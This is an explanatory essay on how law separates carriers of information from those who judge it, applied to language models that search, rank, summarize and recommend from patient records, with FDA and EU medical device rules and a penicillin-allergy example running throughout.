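# When an AI system passes information along and when it makes a judgment

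## What law calls a conduit, and what a language model does to a document

Legal systems have long held those who carry information less responsible for it than those who assess it. A telephone company is not responsible for what callers say on its lines, and a bookshop is seldom responsible for what its books contain, but a newspaper is responsible for its articles and a doctor for a diagnosis. The carrier is called a conduit, meaning a person or system that passes information from a source to a recipient without adding to it, selecting from it or assessing it. Judgment, by contrast, is an assessment or choice that the source did not make. Rival definitions exist, and they classify the hard cases differently. Judges and regulators developed the distinction for telephones, bookshops and filing systems, and now have to apply it to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.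 People use these models to search documents, rank the results and summarize them.

### A sixty-page record with one line that matters

Suppose a patient is in hospital with pneumonia, and a doctor new to the case has to pick an antibiotic. The patient's record is sixty pages long. On page 41, a nurse wrote years earlier that the patient's throat closed up after penicillin and that an ambulance crew had to give adrenaline. No other page mentions the reaction.

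If the old clinic forwards the whole file, the doctor gets sixty pages in the clinic's own words. If a page is missing, a clerk with no medical knowledge can find that out by counting. Converting the file's format, say from a scan to searchable text, also preserves the words when it works. If a smudged "penicillin" comes out as gibberish, anyone can see the error by comparing the text with the scan.

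A keyword search is different because it can leave out a relevant page. Suppose the doctor is short of time and searches for "allergy". Every page that comes back is a true copy, but the search misses page 41 because the nurse never used that word. Only the doctor is in a position to notice, since they know what they typed and that other pages exist. They could try "penicillin" or "reaction", but they would need some reason to suspect a gap. According to *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians with a search function do still miss relevant entries, and safety problems follow.

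Ranking the pages by relevance leaves them all in the list, but page 41 may be in thirtieth place, and a doctor who reads only the top ten won't see it. The doctor also has less information about why the page was missed than with the keyword search, because its position depends on a computed score rather than a word the doctor chose. Someone who read the whole list would find the note. An engineer could also check how far down such notes fall by planting known ones in test records and seeing where they rank.

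A summary gives the doctor one reworded page instead of sixty. It may leave out the reaction, or mention only a "drug allergy" without naming the drug. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation*, an audit of a paper-based hospital in Pakistan, treats an entry that doesn't name the drug as clinically uninterpretable. When the notes omit allergy status altogether, according to the audit, the prescriber "has no signal at the point of decision". A doctor who reads only the summary can't notice the loss, so someone has to go back to the sixty pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

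*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains that such gaps are harder to catch than inventions because a checker can look for each of a summary's claims in the record, but has no fixed set of missing facts to go through. The paper's detector learned from past admissions which sentences clinicians tend to carry into their summaries, then flagged similar sentences that a model-written summary had left out. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 admissions and confirmed a mean of 5.6 real omissions per summary. That count is generous because it includes any candidate that either clinician accepted, but even at half that rate, a missing penicillin note would not be surprising.

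Next, the software lists treatment options. Its output now includes a match between this patient's facts and general medical knowledge, and that match appears nowhere in the record. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models prescribe, describes an almost identical patient. Imaging points to pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic, but a penicillin allergy rules out a whole family of drugs and leads to levofloxacin. If the allergy is left out, amoxicillin-clavulanate, which contains a penicillin, becomes the natural choice. A list headed by that drug looks sensible, and only the patient, if asked, or a pharmacist who has seen the full file could object.

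Recommending a single drug also removes the comparison. Seeing levofloxacin listed next to amoxicillin-clavulanate might at least remind the doctor that some patients cannot take penicillins.

### Why carriers get lighter treatment

Four reasons for treating carriers leniently recur in the cases and rules: the carrier does not know the content, does not control it, could not practically check it, and does not offer an opinion for anyone to rely on.

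The federal district court in New York relied on three of these in *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991). CompuServe ran an online library of publications, including Rumorville, a daily newsletter on broadcast journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded before CompuServe could see it. The makers of a rival news service sued over statements in Rumorville, one of which called their product a "new start-up scam". The judge ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements, and had little or no editorial control once it had agreed to carry a publication. It also could not feasibly examine everything it carried, any more than a library or newsstand could. The judge quoted a 1959 Supreme Court decision on booksellers, which said that a duty to know the contents of every book would demand "so near an approach to omniscience" and that shops would stock only what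 their owners had inspected, leaving readers with fewer books to choose from.

A company can know what a message says without controlling it. In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974), callers to two telephone numbers heard recorded accusations against a bishop. The bishop complained to the telephone company, whose managers listened to the recording, but the messages continued. The company still won in New York's highest court. Judge Gabrielli, concurring, reasoned that the company had no part in preparing or processing the message, and compared it to a firm that leases out a typewriter on which someone else types a libel. On his reasoning, a telephone company keeps its protection even after learning of a libel, unlike a bookseller, who may lose it. For network operators, the European Union's E-Commerce Directive (2000) considers knowledge and control together. Its recital 42 limits the exemption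 from liability to activity of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature", which implies that the operator has neither knowledge of the information nor control over it.

Reliance concerns how the recipient uses the information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, emphasizes it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Congress exempted some of this software on several conditions, one of which is that a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not "rely primarily" on it. FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet that condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

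These four reasons lead to different conclusions when applied to language models. A company that produces millions of summaries a day resembles the bookseller in that it has read none of them and could not check them all by hand. Unlike a bookseller, though, it built and configured the system that composes the sentences. People also rely on the summaries, since they ask for them to avoid reading the original. What a court or agency decides will depend a good deal on which of the four reasons it considers the main one.

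### What hangs on the line in three bodies of law

A product that counts as a medical device must meet FDA requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. FDA's *Medical Device Data Systems* explains that software intended solely to transfer, store, convert or display device data is not a device. *FDA Conforms Regulations to Exclude Certain Software Functions*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that the statute also exempts electronic patient records to the extent that they perform those functions for the equivalent of a paper chart. FDA treats patient summaries differently, grouping them with drug-allergy warnings and prioritized lists of treatments as functions that support a recommendation to a clinician. These functions are exempt from device regulation only if they also meet the other statutory conditions. Software that gives a single directive normally does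 not qualify, but FDA says it will not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The example does not list allergies among the inputs.

A service that only transmits, stores or indexes other people's material may count as an intermediary, which has limited liability when a false statement in that material does harm. In the United States, the central provision is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection does not cover the service's own content.

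Licensing law determines whether a person may do something at all, which is a more basic question. Anyone can publish a leaflet on penicillin allergy, but telling a particular patient which antibiotic to take is practicing medicine, which requires a license. Lawyers and financial advisers work under comparable rules. The usual marker of licensed practice is tailoring, which means applying general knowledge to one person's facts.

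### What a language model does with a document

A language model is a program that computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions, then train it further to follow instructions. To produce an answer, the program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. The user's question and any attached documents form the prompt, which is part of the input for every prediction.

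Even a quotation from a model therefore differs from a forwarded page. Forwarding copies the file, while a model that "quotes" page 41 generates the words again, and the result usually matches the original but isn't guaranteed to. The model can also draw on its training, so a reader can't tell just by looking at a sentence about penicillin whether it came from the record or from medical writing in the training data.

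A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. Sixty pages come to very roughly 40,000 tokens, which a recent model can hold in full. Many hospital records are far longer. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 68 Stanford patients. The median patient had 400 notes, and one had 9,319. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step picks passages and the model writes from those.

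Before the doctor asks a question, the software splits the record into passages and indexes them. It then ranks the passages by the words they share with the question or by closeness of meaning, measured as a similarity score. The top passages (in one Stanford set-up, 50 documents) go into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. The answer can't include what is on a page the search did not pick, unless the model guesses it correctly. In agentic versions, the model runs its own searches, reads the results and searches again until it meets a stopping condition.

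The crudest alternative is to fill the window with the most recent notes, but that is also a selection, and a bad one for finding old reactions. Cahoon and colleagues found that for 63 of their 508 questions, the earliest supporting fact was more than 180,000 tokens back, beyond one of the cut-offs they tested.

The researchers tested nine models with five ways of giving them the record, and the best combination recovered 78% of the facts in answers that clinicians had validated. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers were faithful to the record. The 78% probably understates the models' performance somewhat, because clinicians differ about what belongs in a good answer and the researchers found that scoring against a single reference answer is too harsh. Even so, the models left out facts the clinicians wanted much more often than they invented facts.

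A model can still make mistakes when the right page is in its prompt. In the prescribing test by Chen and colleagues, every model received text listing the patient's allergies, yet GPT-5.4 selected the blood thinner enoxaparin for a patient with a documented allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt eliminated 85.4% of such errors, so the position of the information made much of the difference.

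### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Disputes about conduits often mix up four questions: whether the content changed, whether somebody selected it, whose statement it is, and whether it affected a decision.

Comparing a model's output with the source shows whether the model changed the content. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example, in which a summary altered the stated severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve. The tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so the example doesn't show how often current models make such errors.

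A system can select information without changing any of it, as the keyword search shows. Software makers tend to overlook this. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a published design for a tool that summarizes patient records, describes its goal as "presenting available information in a consistent and reviewable format", which sounds like a conduit. It also says that summarizing requires "careful resource selection". Both descriptions are accurate, but the second doesn't fit a conduit because it involves selection.

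Whose statement something is depends on legal attribution, which comparing texts can't settle. A newspaper can print a quotation word for word and still be legally responsible for it, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*. Their article discusses a June 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for its AI overviews, the model-written answers that appear above a search engine's links. According to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), the Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own content and not as search results, and Google said it would appeal.

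Measuring the effect on a decision requires evidence about what people do. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, counted what clinicians did after seeing a model's suggestions. They changed nothing because of the model in 62% of encounters, made minor changes in 24% and made major ones in 13%. These figures may miss some effects, since a clinician who changes nothing may have become more confident in a plan that deserved a second look. A carrier can also have a large effect on a decision without becoming an adviser. If the old clinic forwards all sixty pages and the doctor changes the prescription completely after reading page 41, the clinic still made no assessment when it sent the file.

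## Carrying information without changing it: telephone, credit and medical data rules

If the old clinic faxes its sixty pages to the hospital, the telephone company that carries them is a conduit in the strictest legal sense. American communications law calls this service "telecommunications" and defines it as transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content of the information". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes this definition in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025).

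*Title 47* of the U.S. Code defines the contrasting category, an "information service", as offering a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information" over telecommunications. The definition excludes managing the network itself, so a telephone company can use computers to route calls and remain a carrier.

Altering a message is therefore only one way a service can stop counting as a conduit. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, drew a similar boundary between "basic" service, such as an ordinary telephone line, and "enhanced" service, in which a computer does something more for the customer. An enhanced service may leave content unchanged and "simply involve subscriber interaction with stored information", the FCC wrote in a passage the Sixth Circuit quotes.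 An online search of the patient's record would count as enhanced even if it returned every page unchanged.

In telecommunications, being a conduit brings more regulation. A telecommunications company is a common carrier, like a railway, and must charge reasonable rates and not discriminate among customers. Broadband companies therefore argued that they were more than conduits. In 2015 the FCC classified them as telecommunications carriers to stop them from slowing or blocking websites, a policy known as net neutrality. It reversed that classification in 2018 and restored it in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit set aside the 2024 order and held that broadband is an information service.

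The judges reasoned that to count as an information service, a provider only has to offer customers the capability to retrieve or process information, even if it does neither itself. Someone who can stream a film from Netflix's servers has that capability. The FCC objected that this would make telephone companies information services too, since callers also get information from the people they call. The court answered that a telephone line carries speech as the speaker creates it, while a broadband customer reaches data stored on a computer. It dismissed voicemail as an extra that doesn't change what the telephone service is.

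That answer is hard to reconcile with the recorded accusations in the *Anderson* case. Those callers also reached a stored recording, on equipment that the telephone company's customer used, much as broadband customers reach Netflix. In any event, the ruling does not depend on whether broadband companies alter what they carry. If the clinic emails the file instead of faxing it, the company carrying it falls outside the strict definition even if every word arrives intact.

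### Credit reporting: collecting is enough

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people rights over reports that others use to decide whether to lend to them or hire them. It applies to a business that regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information about consumers to supply such reports to third parties, and either activity is enough. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission wrote in a 2011 report that a firm performing only mechanical tasks in transmitting the information does neither, and gave telephone, internet and courier companies as examples. By contrast, a firm that gathers court records from three counties and sells them word for word has assembled information, even though it hasn't changed or evaluated any of it.

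A 2026 lawsuit over hiring software tests both verbs. Eightfold AI sells employers a system that predicts whether applicants will suit a job. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which the legal group Towards Justice filed for two applicants, alleges that the system scores people from 0 to 5. The system also labels some of them a "team player" or an "introvert" before a person reads the application, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The applicants argue that the score is a consumer report, so they should have received disclosures and a chance to correct mistakes.

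Eightfold describes itself as a software company whose customers use the product internally to analyze information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It does not defend itself as a mere carrier. In its July reply brief, summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports. The applicants allege that it collects social media profiles, location data and online activity.

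That factual dispute matters because of *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), in which the federal appeals court covering California held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency when lenders ran its underwriting software. The majority reasoned that the lender using a tool does the evaluating, not the toolmaker. Eightfold makes a similar argument, which is serious if the employer supplies all the data but much weaker if Eightfold gathers information on applicants itself. The Eightfold case moved from state to federal court early in 2026. In October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described it as testing whether scoring tools come under the Act.

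### The 2011 rule on medical device data

Medical device law has the most detailed account of what a carrier may do to information. Hospitals need software that moves readings from ventilators, heart monitors and glucose meters into patient records. American law initially placed this software in class III, the category for the riskiest devices, because new types of device go there until the regulator reclassifies them. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011) moved it to class I, the lowest category, provided that it did no more than four things with the data:

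- transfer it
- store it
- convert it from one format to another "in accordance with a preset specification"
- display it

Software with any further function did not qualify. The rule also barred a data system from controlling other devices, although the system could pass along a command that came from elsewhere. For instance, it could relay a signal to change a drug pump's flow rate but could not generate the signal.

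FDA gave strict answers when manufacturers and hospitals asked about borderline products. It explained that a "preset specification" is a standardized translation between formats, such as converting readings to PDF or to HL7, a common standard for exchanging health data. Turning a column of numbers into a graph did not count, even though the numbers stay the same. FDA grouped graphing with flagging, prioritizing and analyzing as uses that "add value or knowledge to the existing data". This makes some sense, since a doctor may notice a falling blood pressure on a graph and miss it in a column, but it implies that making information easier to understand is already more than carrying it.

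A data system was allowed to store and display a heart monitor's alarm as part of the patient's history, but FDA required it to do so "without analysis or specific recognition of the intent or significance of that data". It could also warn of its own malfunctions. If it compared the heart rate with a limit and raised its own alarm, it counted as a different kind of device, even if the alarm was for a minor condition.

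FDA's draft rule would have required makers to notify it before selling systems that compress data irreversibly, so that the original can't be rebuilt exactly. Commenters asked whether rounding would count. FDA dropped the requirement, concluding that ordinary quality controls were sufficient. A system that discarded some of the data could therefore still count as a carrier. Drawing a line through the numbers disqualified a system even if it kept all of them.

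FDA also deleted the word "retrieval" from the rule, explaining that "transfer" already covered the function. FDA's *Identifying an MDDS* lists storage and retrieval together among the permitted uses, so fetching a stored reading seems to count as carrying it. The examples are simple, such as storing blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later, and don't involve a program working out which readings the doctor ought to see.

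### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 2011 rule still treated carriers as medical devices, because a lost or garbled reading can lead to the wrong treatment. By 2015 FDA considered the risk low enough to stop enforcing the requirements. Congress went further in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(D) to the main federal statute on drugs and devices. Under that section, software that performs the four functions is no longer a device unless its maker also intends it to "interpret or analyze" the data. Hardware that does the same things is still a device, but FDA does not enforce the requirements against it.

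According to FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, the exclusion covers raw readings, a health professional's findings about the data, and general background information about a test. Software can therefore display a radiologist's conclusion that an X-ray shows pneumonia, because the radiologist made that judgment before the software received it. Software that examines the X-ray and reaches the same conclusion is interpreting the image.

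Congress wrote "converting formats" and left out the phrase "preset specification". FDA put the phrase back when it described permitted conversion in its current guidance, *Medical Device Data Systems, Medical Image Storage Devices* (2022). The guidance is not binding, so a company could argue that the statute allows conversions that follow no fixed specification. The company would still have to show that its software doesn't interpret the data.

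Under the 2022 guidance, whether a product counts as a device also depends on how urgently someone will use the information. An app that remotely displays readings from a glucose meter is not a device if the person wearing the meter can also review them and nobody is supposed to act on the display immediately. A home display meant to alert a caregiver to act at once is a device, even if it shows the same number. FDA also regulates software that raises alarms or prioritizes patients on a shared screen, because it considers both to involve analysis.

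Interpretation may make such a difference because it changes the evidence needed to show that a product has failed. FDA wrote in 2011 that regulation should depend mainly on the risk to patients if a product fails to perform to its specifications. A tester can establish that a carrier has failed by comparing what went in with what came out. That comparison can't show whether software was right to call a heart rhythm dangerous, which takes clinical evidence, such as how often the alarm misses a real emergency. FDA doesn't set out this argument in full, but it fits the agency's emphasis on quality controls for carriers.

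Software that interprets data can still fall outside device regulation if it meets the four criteria of the separate exclusion for clinical decision support. FDA applies the rules to each function separately, so a product can combine an unregulated display with a regulated alarm. The agency may still examine how the display affects the alarm's safety.

### Europe draws a similar line at the patient's own data

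The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the question in *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16) in December 2017. France required certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips sold a program for intensive care and anesthesia that checked for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. Philips and Snitem, a trade association for device makers, argued that the program was already a medical device under EU law, so France could not require further certification.

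The court held that such checking makes software a medical device, even though the software never acts on the patient's body. The software uses the patient's data to analyze the drugs the doctor is considering. The judges distinguished this from software that only archives, collects and transmits data, and from software that displays the contraindications in a manufacturer's instructions. If a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose are medical devices.

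In the pneumonia example, a screen would be carrying information if it showed the standard warning that amoxicillin-clavulanate is unsuitable for people allergic to penicillin. If the software matched that warning to page 41 and alerted the doctor, that function would be a medical device, even if the warning's wording were identical.

European regulators apply the distinction through MDCG 2019-11, guidance issued in 2019 and revised in June 2025. Under this guidance, software is not a medical device if it only stores, archives, communicates or runs simple searches on data, or compresses it losslessly, so that the original can be reconstructed exactly. Software that does more is a device only if it also serves a medical purpose and benefits individual patients.

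"Simple search" means retrieving records by matching them to search criteria, as a library catalogue does. The guidance contrasts this with search that interprets, for example by identifying medical findings in a health record. A program that looks for the word "allergy" is close to simple search. A program that finds page 41 because it relates a closed throat after penicillin to allergy has arguably identified a medical finding. This makes it much more useful to the doctor, but weakens its claim to be a conduit.

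The European guidance is stricter about lost data than FDA's 2011 rule, because its list includes only lossless compression. It is more flexible about presentation, since changing how data looks for compatibility or cosmetic reasons doesn't normally make software a medical device, while enhancing part of a scan to support a diagnosis does. Software that displays a plain graph could therefore avoid being classed as a device in Europe, depending on what its maker says it is for. Neither the guidance nor the FDA rule has much to do with the EU's "mere conduit" immunity, which protects network operators from liability for other people's content.

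### Is a conversion by language model still preset?

Converting a laboratory result to different units doesn't require assessing the patient, but rounding can still introduce errors that matter. American laboratories report glucose in milligrams per deciliter and many European ones in millimoles per liter, and dividing by about 18 converts the first to the second. The factor is different for cholesterol, so the software has to know what the laboratory measured. A fasting glucose of 125 mg/dL is just under the usual threshold for diabetes and converts to 6.9 mmol/L. A program that rounded to whole numbers would show 7, which is the threshold.

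A conversion has to follow a rule chosen in advance, and its output has to mean the same thing as its input. Changing a glucose reading from 7 millimoles per liter to 126 milligrams per deciliter meets both requirements. The Apgar score also follows a fixed formula, adding up five marks of 0, 1 or 2 to rate a newborn baby, but the total is a new statement about the baby. FDA expected Apgar software to fall outside the 2011 rule, along with alarms that use preset clinical limits.

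Translation between human languages has no fixed table to follow. When FDA wrote that a data system may convert data into "different languages", it meant those used by equipment from different vendors. Suppose a Spanish-speaking nurse wrote that penicillin *le cayó mal* to the patient, meaning roughly that it disagreed with them. Translating this as "allergic to penicillin" would turn a vague complaint into a diagnosis. A translator could keep the vagueness by writing "penicillin disagreed with the patient", but it would still take some judgment to see that the vagueness was worth keeping.

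Another federal provision is more permissive about translation. An exception concerning commercial material on the web, reproduced by govinfo, covers "formatting, or translation" of another person's communication "without selection or alteration". This assumes that someone can translate a communication without altering it, which is reasonable for computer formats and many everyday sentences, but not for the nurse's note.

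A language model could convert medical data in two ways. An engineer might ask it to write a program that turns ventilator readings into HL7, then test the program and install it. The installed program follows a fixed specification, so it hardly matters that a model wrote it. Alternatively, the model could generate the HL7 version of every record itself. Software can force its output into the correct fields, but the model might still copy a number wrongly, and there is no written translation rule to check the output against. The hospital could catch many errors by comparing every number with the original, but the conversion would still be hard to call preset under FDA's definition.

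Scanning software complicates this objection because it also makes statistical guesses, though only about which letters are on the page. Converting page 41 into a coded allergy entry requires more than reading the letters. HL7's newer standard, FHIR, has fields for whether a reaction is an allergy or an intolerance and for how dangerous another exposure could be. The nurse wrote that the patient's throat closed up but didn't code either field, so whoever fills in "allergy" and "high" is interpreting the note, even if the answers are obvious.

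### Where the rules divide the pneumonia example

The medical data rules apply to the patient's file only by analogy. Page 41 is a nurse's note and did not come from a device, so the separate exemption for electronic patient records matters more in practice. Still, the medical data rules are fairly clear about which steps count as carrying information.

| Step | US telecommunications definition | US device-data rules | EU device guidance |
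|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the file | Carrying | Carrying | Carrying |
| Convert its format | More than carrying | Carrying, if preset | Probably carrying |
| Search for a keyword | More than carrying | Probably carrying | Carrying, if a simple search |
| Rank the pages | More than carrying | More than carrying | Probably more than carrying |
| Summarize, list treatments or recommend one | More than carrying | More than carrying | More than carrying |

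How FDA would treat ranking is less certain than the table suggests. FDA's 2011 answer covered prioritizing data in general, while the 2022 guidance mentions prioritizing on screens that show several patients. Sorting one patient's pages by date would probably be acceptable under either, but sorting them by relevance to pneumonia requires estimating what matters medically.

Credit reporting law would separate the steps differently. A courier who delivers the file only transmits it, but a company that collects a patient's files from three clinics to sell as reports on the patient is assembling them, even before anyone searches or ranks a page.

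Keyword search is an awkward case because it would probably count as carrying information under both sets of device rules, even though it can miss page 41.

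## Medical software that informs a clinician and medical software that decides

Software that summarizes a record or recommends a drug does more than carry data, but American law does not always treat it as a medical device. The 2016 statute that released data-transfer software from device regulation also released some clinical decision support software. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), such software escapes regulation only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

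1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
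4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it.

On January 6, 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. A corrected version issued on January 29 removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, which the National Law Review had suspected was an oversight. FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but the guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a maker might describe to users.

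### One potassium result or a stream of glucose readings

Criterion 1 concerns only what goes into the software. A laboratory instrument measures potassium by producing an electrical response to a blood sample. Software that turns this response into a potassium level fails the criterion and is a device. Software that takes the finished result from the patient's record, such as 4.0 millimoles per liter, meets the criterion because FDA considers it medical information.

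A single glucose test passes for the same reason, but a continuous glucose monitor produces repeated measurements, which FDA calls a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements, and its examples don't set a clear dividing line. Software can interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry without being a device, but not hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings. A series of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, also counts as a pattern when software uses a day's results to estimate the size of a heart attack.

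The same criterion separates software that reads a scan from software that reads a radiologist's description of it. Software that examines the pneumonia patient's chest X-ray is a device. If the software instead summarizes a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The doctor might see the same sentence on the screen in both cases, but can check the summary against the radiologist's own words, while checking the software's reading of an X-ray takes skill in reading X-rays.

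Criterion 2 depends on whether the medical profession accepts the information as relevant. In 2022 FDA limited patient information to the kind that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients. In the law-firm commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call that standard unclear. Under the 2026 version, less commonly discussed information can also qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed research, support its relevance. A genetic variant with no established connection to heart disease would not qualify as an input to a heart-risk calculator, even if the maker's own data suggested it improved predictions.

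### When the software offers only one option

Criterion 3 distinguishes recommendations from directives. FDA's examples of permitted software include a program that lists guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms. The software may also rank the options by priority. Software fails the criterion if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", or if its maker intends it to replace the professional's judgment.

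In 2022 FDA took the position that software giving a single answer was a device. As a result, many developers deliberately designed their products to show several options, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*. When only one option made sense, listing more could help the software avoid being classed as a device without helping the doctor.

FDA's 2026 exception for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate is a form of enforcement discretion. For a developer, this has much the same immediate effect as an exclusion, but it is less secure. Congress created the exclusion, and the government can withdraw it from a piece of software only by giving notice, taking comments and issuing a final order finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software under enforcement discretion is still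 legally a device, and FDA has only announced that it doesn't intend to apply the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA could withdraw this discretion, and wonder why the agency didn't interpret Criterion 3 more broadly instead. FDA made the January changes without first seeking public comment, so it could presumably reverse them the same way.

The policy does not cover every product that gives one answer. The consultancy Hardian Health explains in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that FDA still expects software to list all the clinically appropriate options, but accepts that there may be only one. FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

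The pneumonia example shows why a definition would be hard to write. If the software has found the penicillin allergy on page 41, it can rule out many of the usual drugs, and levofloxacin may be the only sensible suggestion. For a patient without the allergy, several antibiotics are reasonable, and a program that named only one would seem to fall outside the policy. The same product could qualify for one patient and not for the next. To decide whether it qualifies, someone has to judge how many good options each patient has, which is part of what the doctor wanted help with.

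FDA's examples don't fit its rule strictly. One program predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble, but a risk score isn't a treatment option. Another drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account, which suggests that more than one plan could be appropriate.

### Whether the clinician can check the answer

Whether software meets Criterion 4 depends on what it provides alongside its recommendation. FDA advises makers to describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient data for the professional.

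Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in the supporting material the software provides. One program ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, both using the outcomes of clinical studies. Both are for professionals who have time to read the studies. The cancer program is excluded from the definition of a device because it provides the full study reports, shows which studies most closely match the patient and includes the drugs' warnings. The depression program is a device because it does none of this.

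FDA wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it is unclear what a language model would have to provide to meet that requirement. The model can cite a guideline and the patient facts that support its recommendation, and a doctor can check both. But the reasons it writes down are not necessarily the ones that produced the answer. A model with good citations could pass if a sound justification is enough, but few models could if the explanation has to describe the actual computation.

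The professional also needs time to check the software's output. In FDA's heart-risk example, software uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if the software predicts future risk in general, but it does intend to oversee the software as a device if it uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours. A doctor who learns of a long-term risk can repeat the blood pressure reading or look up the research, but a warning about the next 24 hours leaves little time for either.

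Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA doesn't say how far ahead software has to predict. FDA's other examples help only a little. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can receive enforcement discretion, while software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure, with no time frame given, is a device. FDA tolerates software that suggests an antibiotic but regulates software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the staff. The pneumonia patient could move from the first situation to the second within hours.

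FDA's concern about time is partly a concern about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. In its 2026 guidance, FDA removed a discussion of this bias from Criterion 3 and placed one under Criterion 4. There it describes two kinds of error: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, a note on JD Supra, reports that the guidance "removes a discussion" of automation bias and urgency, and concludes that more software can now escape regulation. But software has to meet all four criteria, so moving the discussion doesn't by itself exempt any additional products. Even the policy on single recommendations applies only to software that meets Criterion 4.

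The law firm Cooley correctly describes the move in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), but objects that FDA cites only one source for its concern, a 2004 aerospace conference paper that predates the widespread use of smartphones. That is weak support for a rule about doctors, though it doesn't show that the concern is mistaken.

### A model that summarizes the chart

Suppose the hospital installs a language model that reduces the patient's sixty pages to one. The FDA doesn't count software that "solely" displays or prints medical information as decision support. A program for viewing scanned pages fits that description, but the language model doesn't fit it well, because it selects information and rewords it.

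A more promising category is "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)", which FDA lists among the functions that meet Criterion 3. Hardian Health takes this to mean that generating such summaries is not a device function. That goes slightly too far, since the software must also meet the other three criteria. Neither of FDA's two detailed examples condenses years of notes for a doctor who is new to the patient. One program recommends checks before a patient goes home, such as a pain assessment. The other gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps for the discharge papers.

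A summary might also count as clinical documentation. Covington notes that FDA has previously described software that facilitates such documentation as administrative support, which would not need to meet the four criteria. That description fits a model that drafts a letter after the doctor has chosen a treatment better than it fits a model that writes a summary for the doctor to read before choosing. The same model could do both, so whether it counts as administrative support depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

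Even then, the status of a summary can depend on where each sentence came from. FDA's examples suggest the following results for a summary that the doctor has time to review:

| Sentence in the summary | What the software used | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| "Throat closed up after penicillin" | The nurse's note on page 41 | Not a device |
| "Penicillin allergy: avoid amoxicillin-clavulanate" | The nurse's note and the drug's official label | Not a device |
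| "X-ray shows pneumonia" | The radiologist's report | Not a device |
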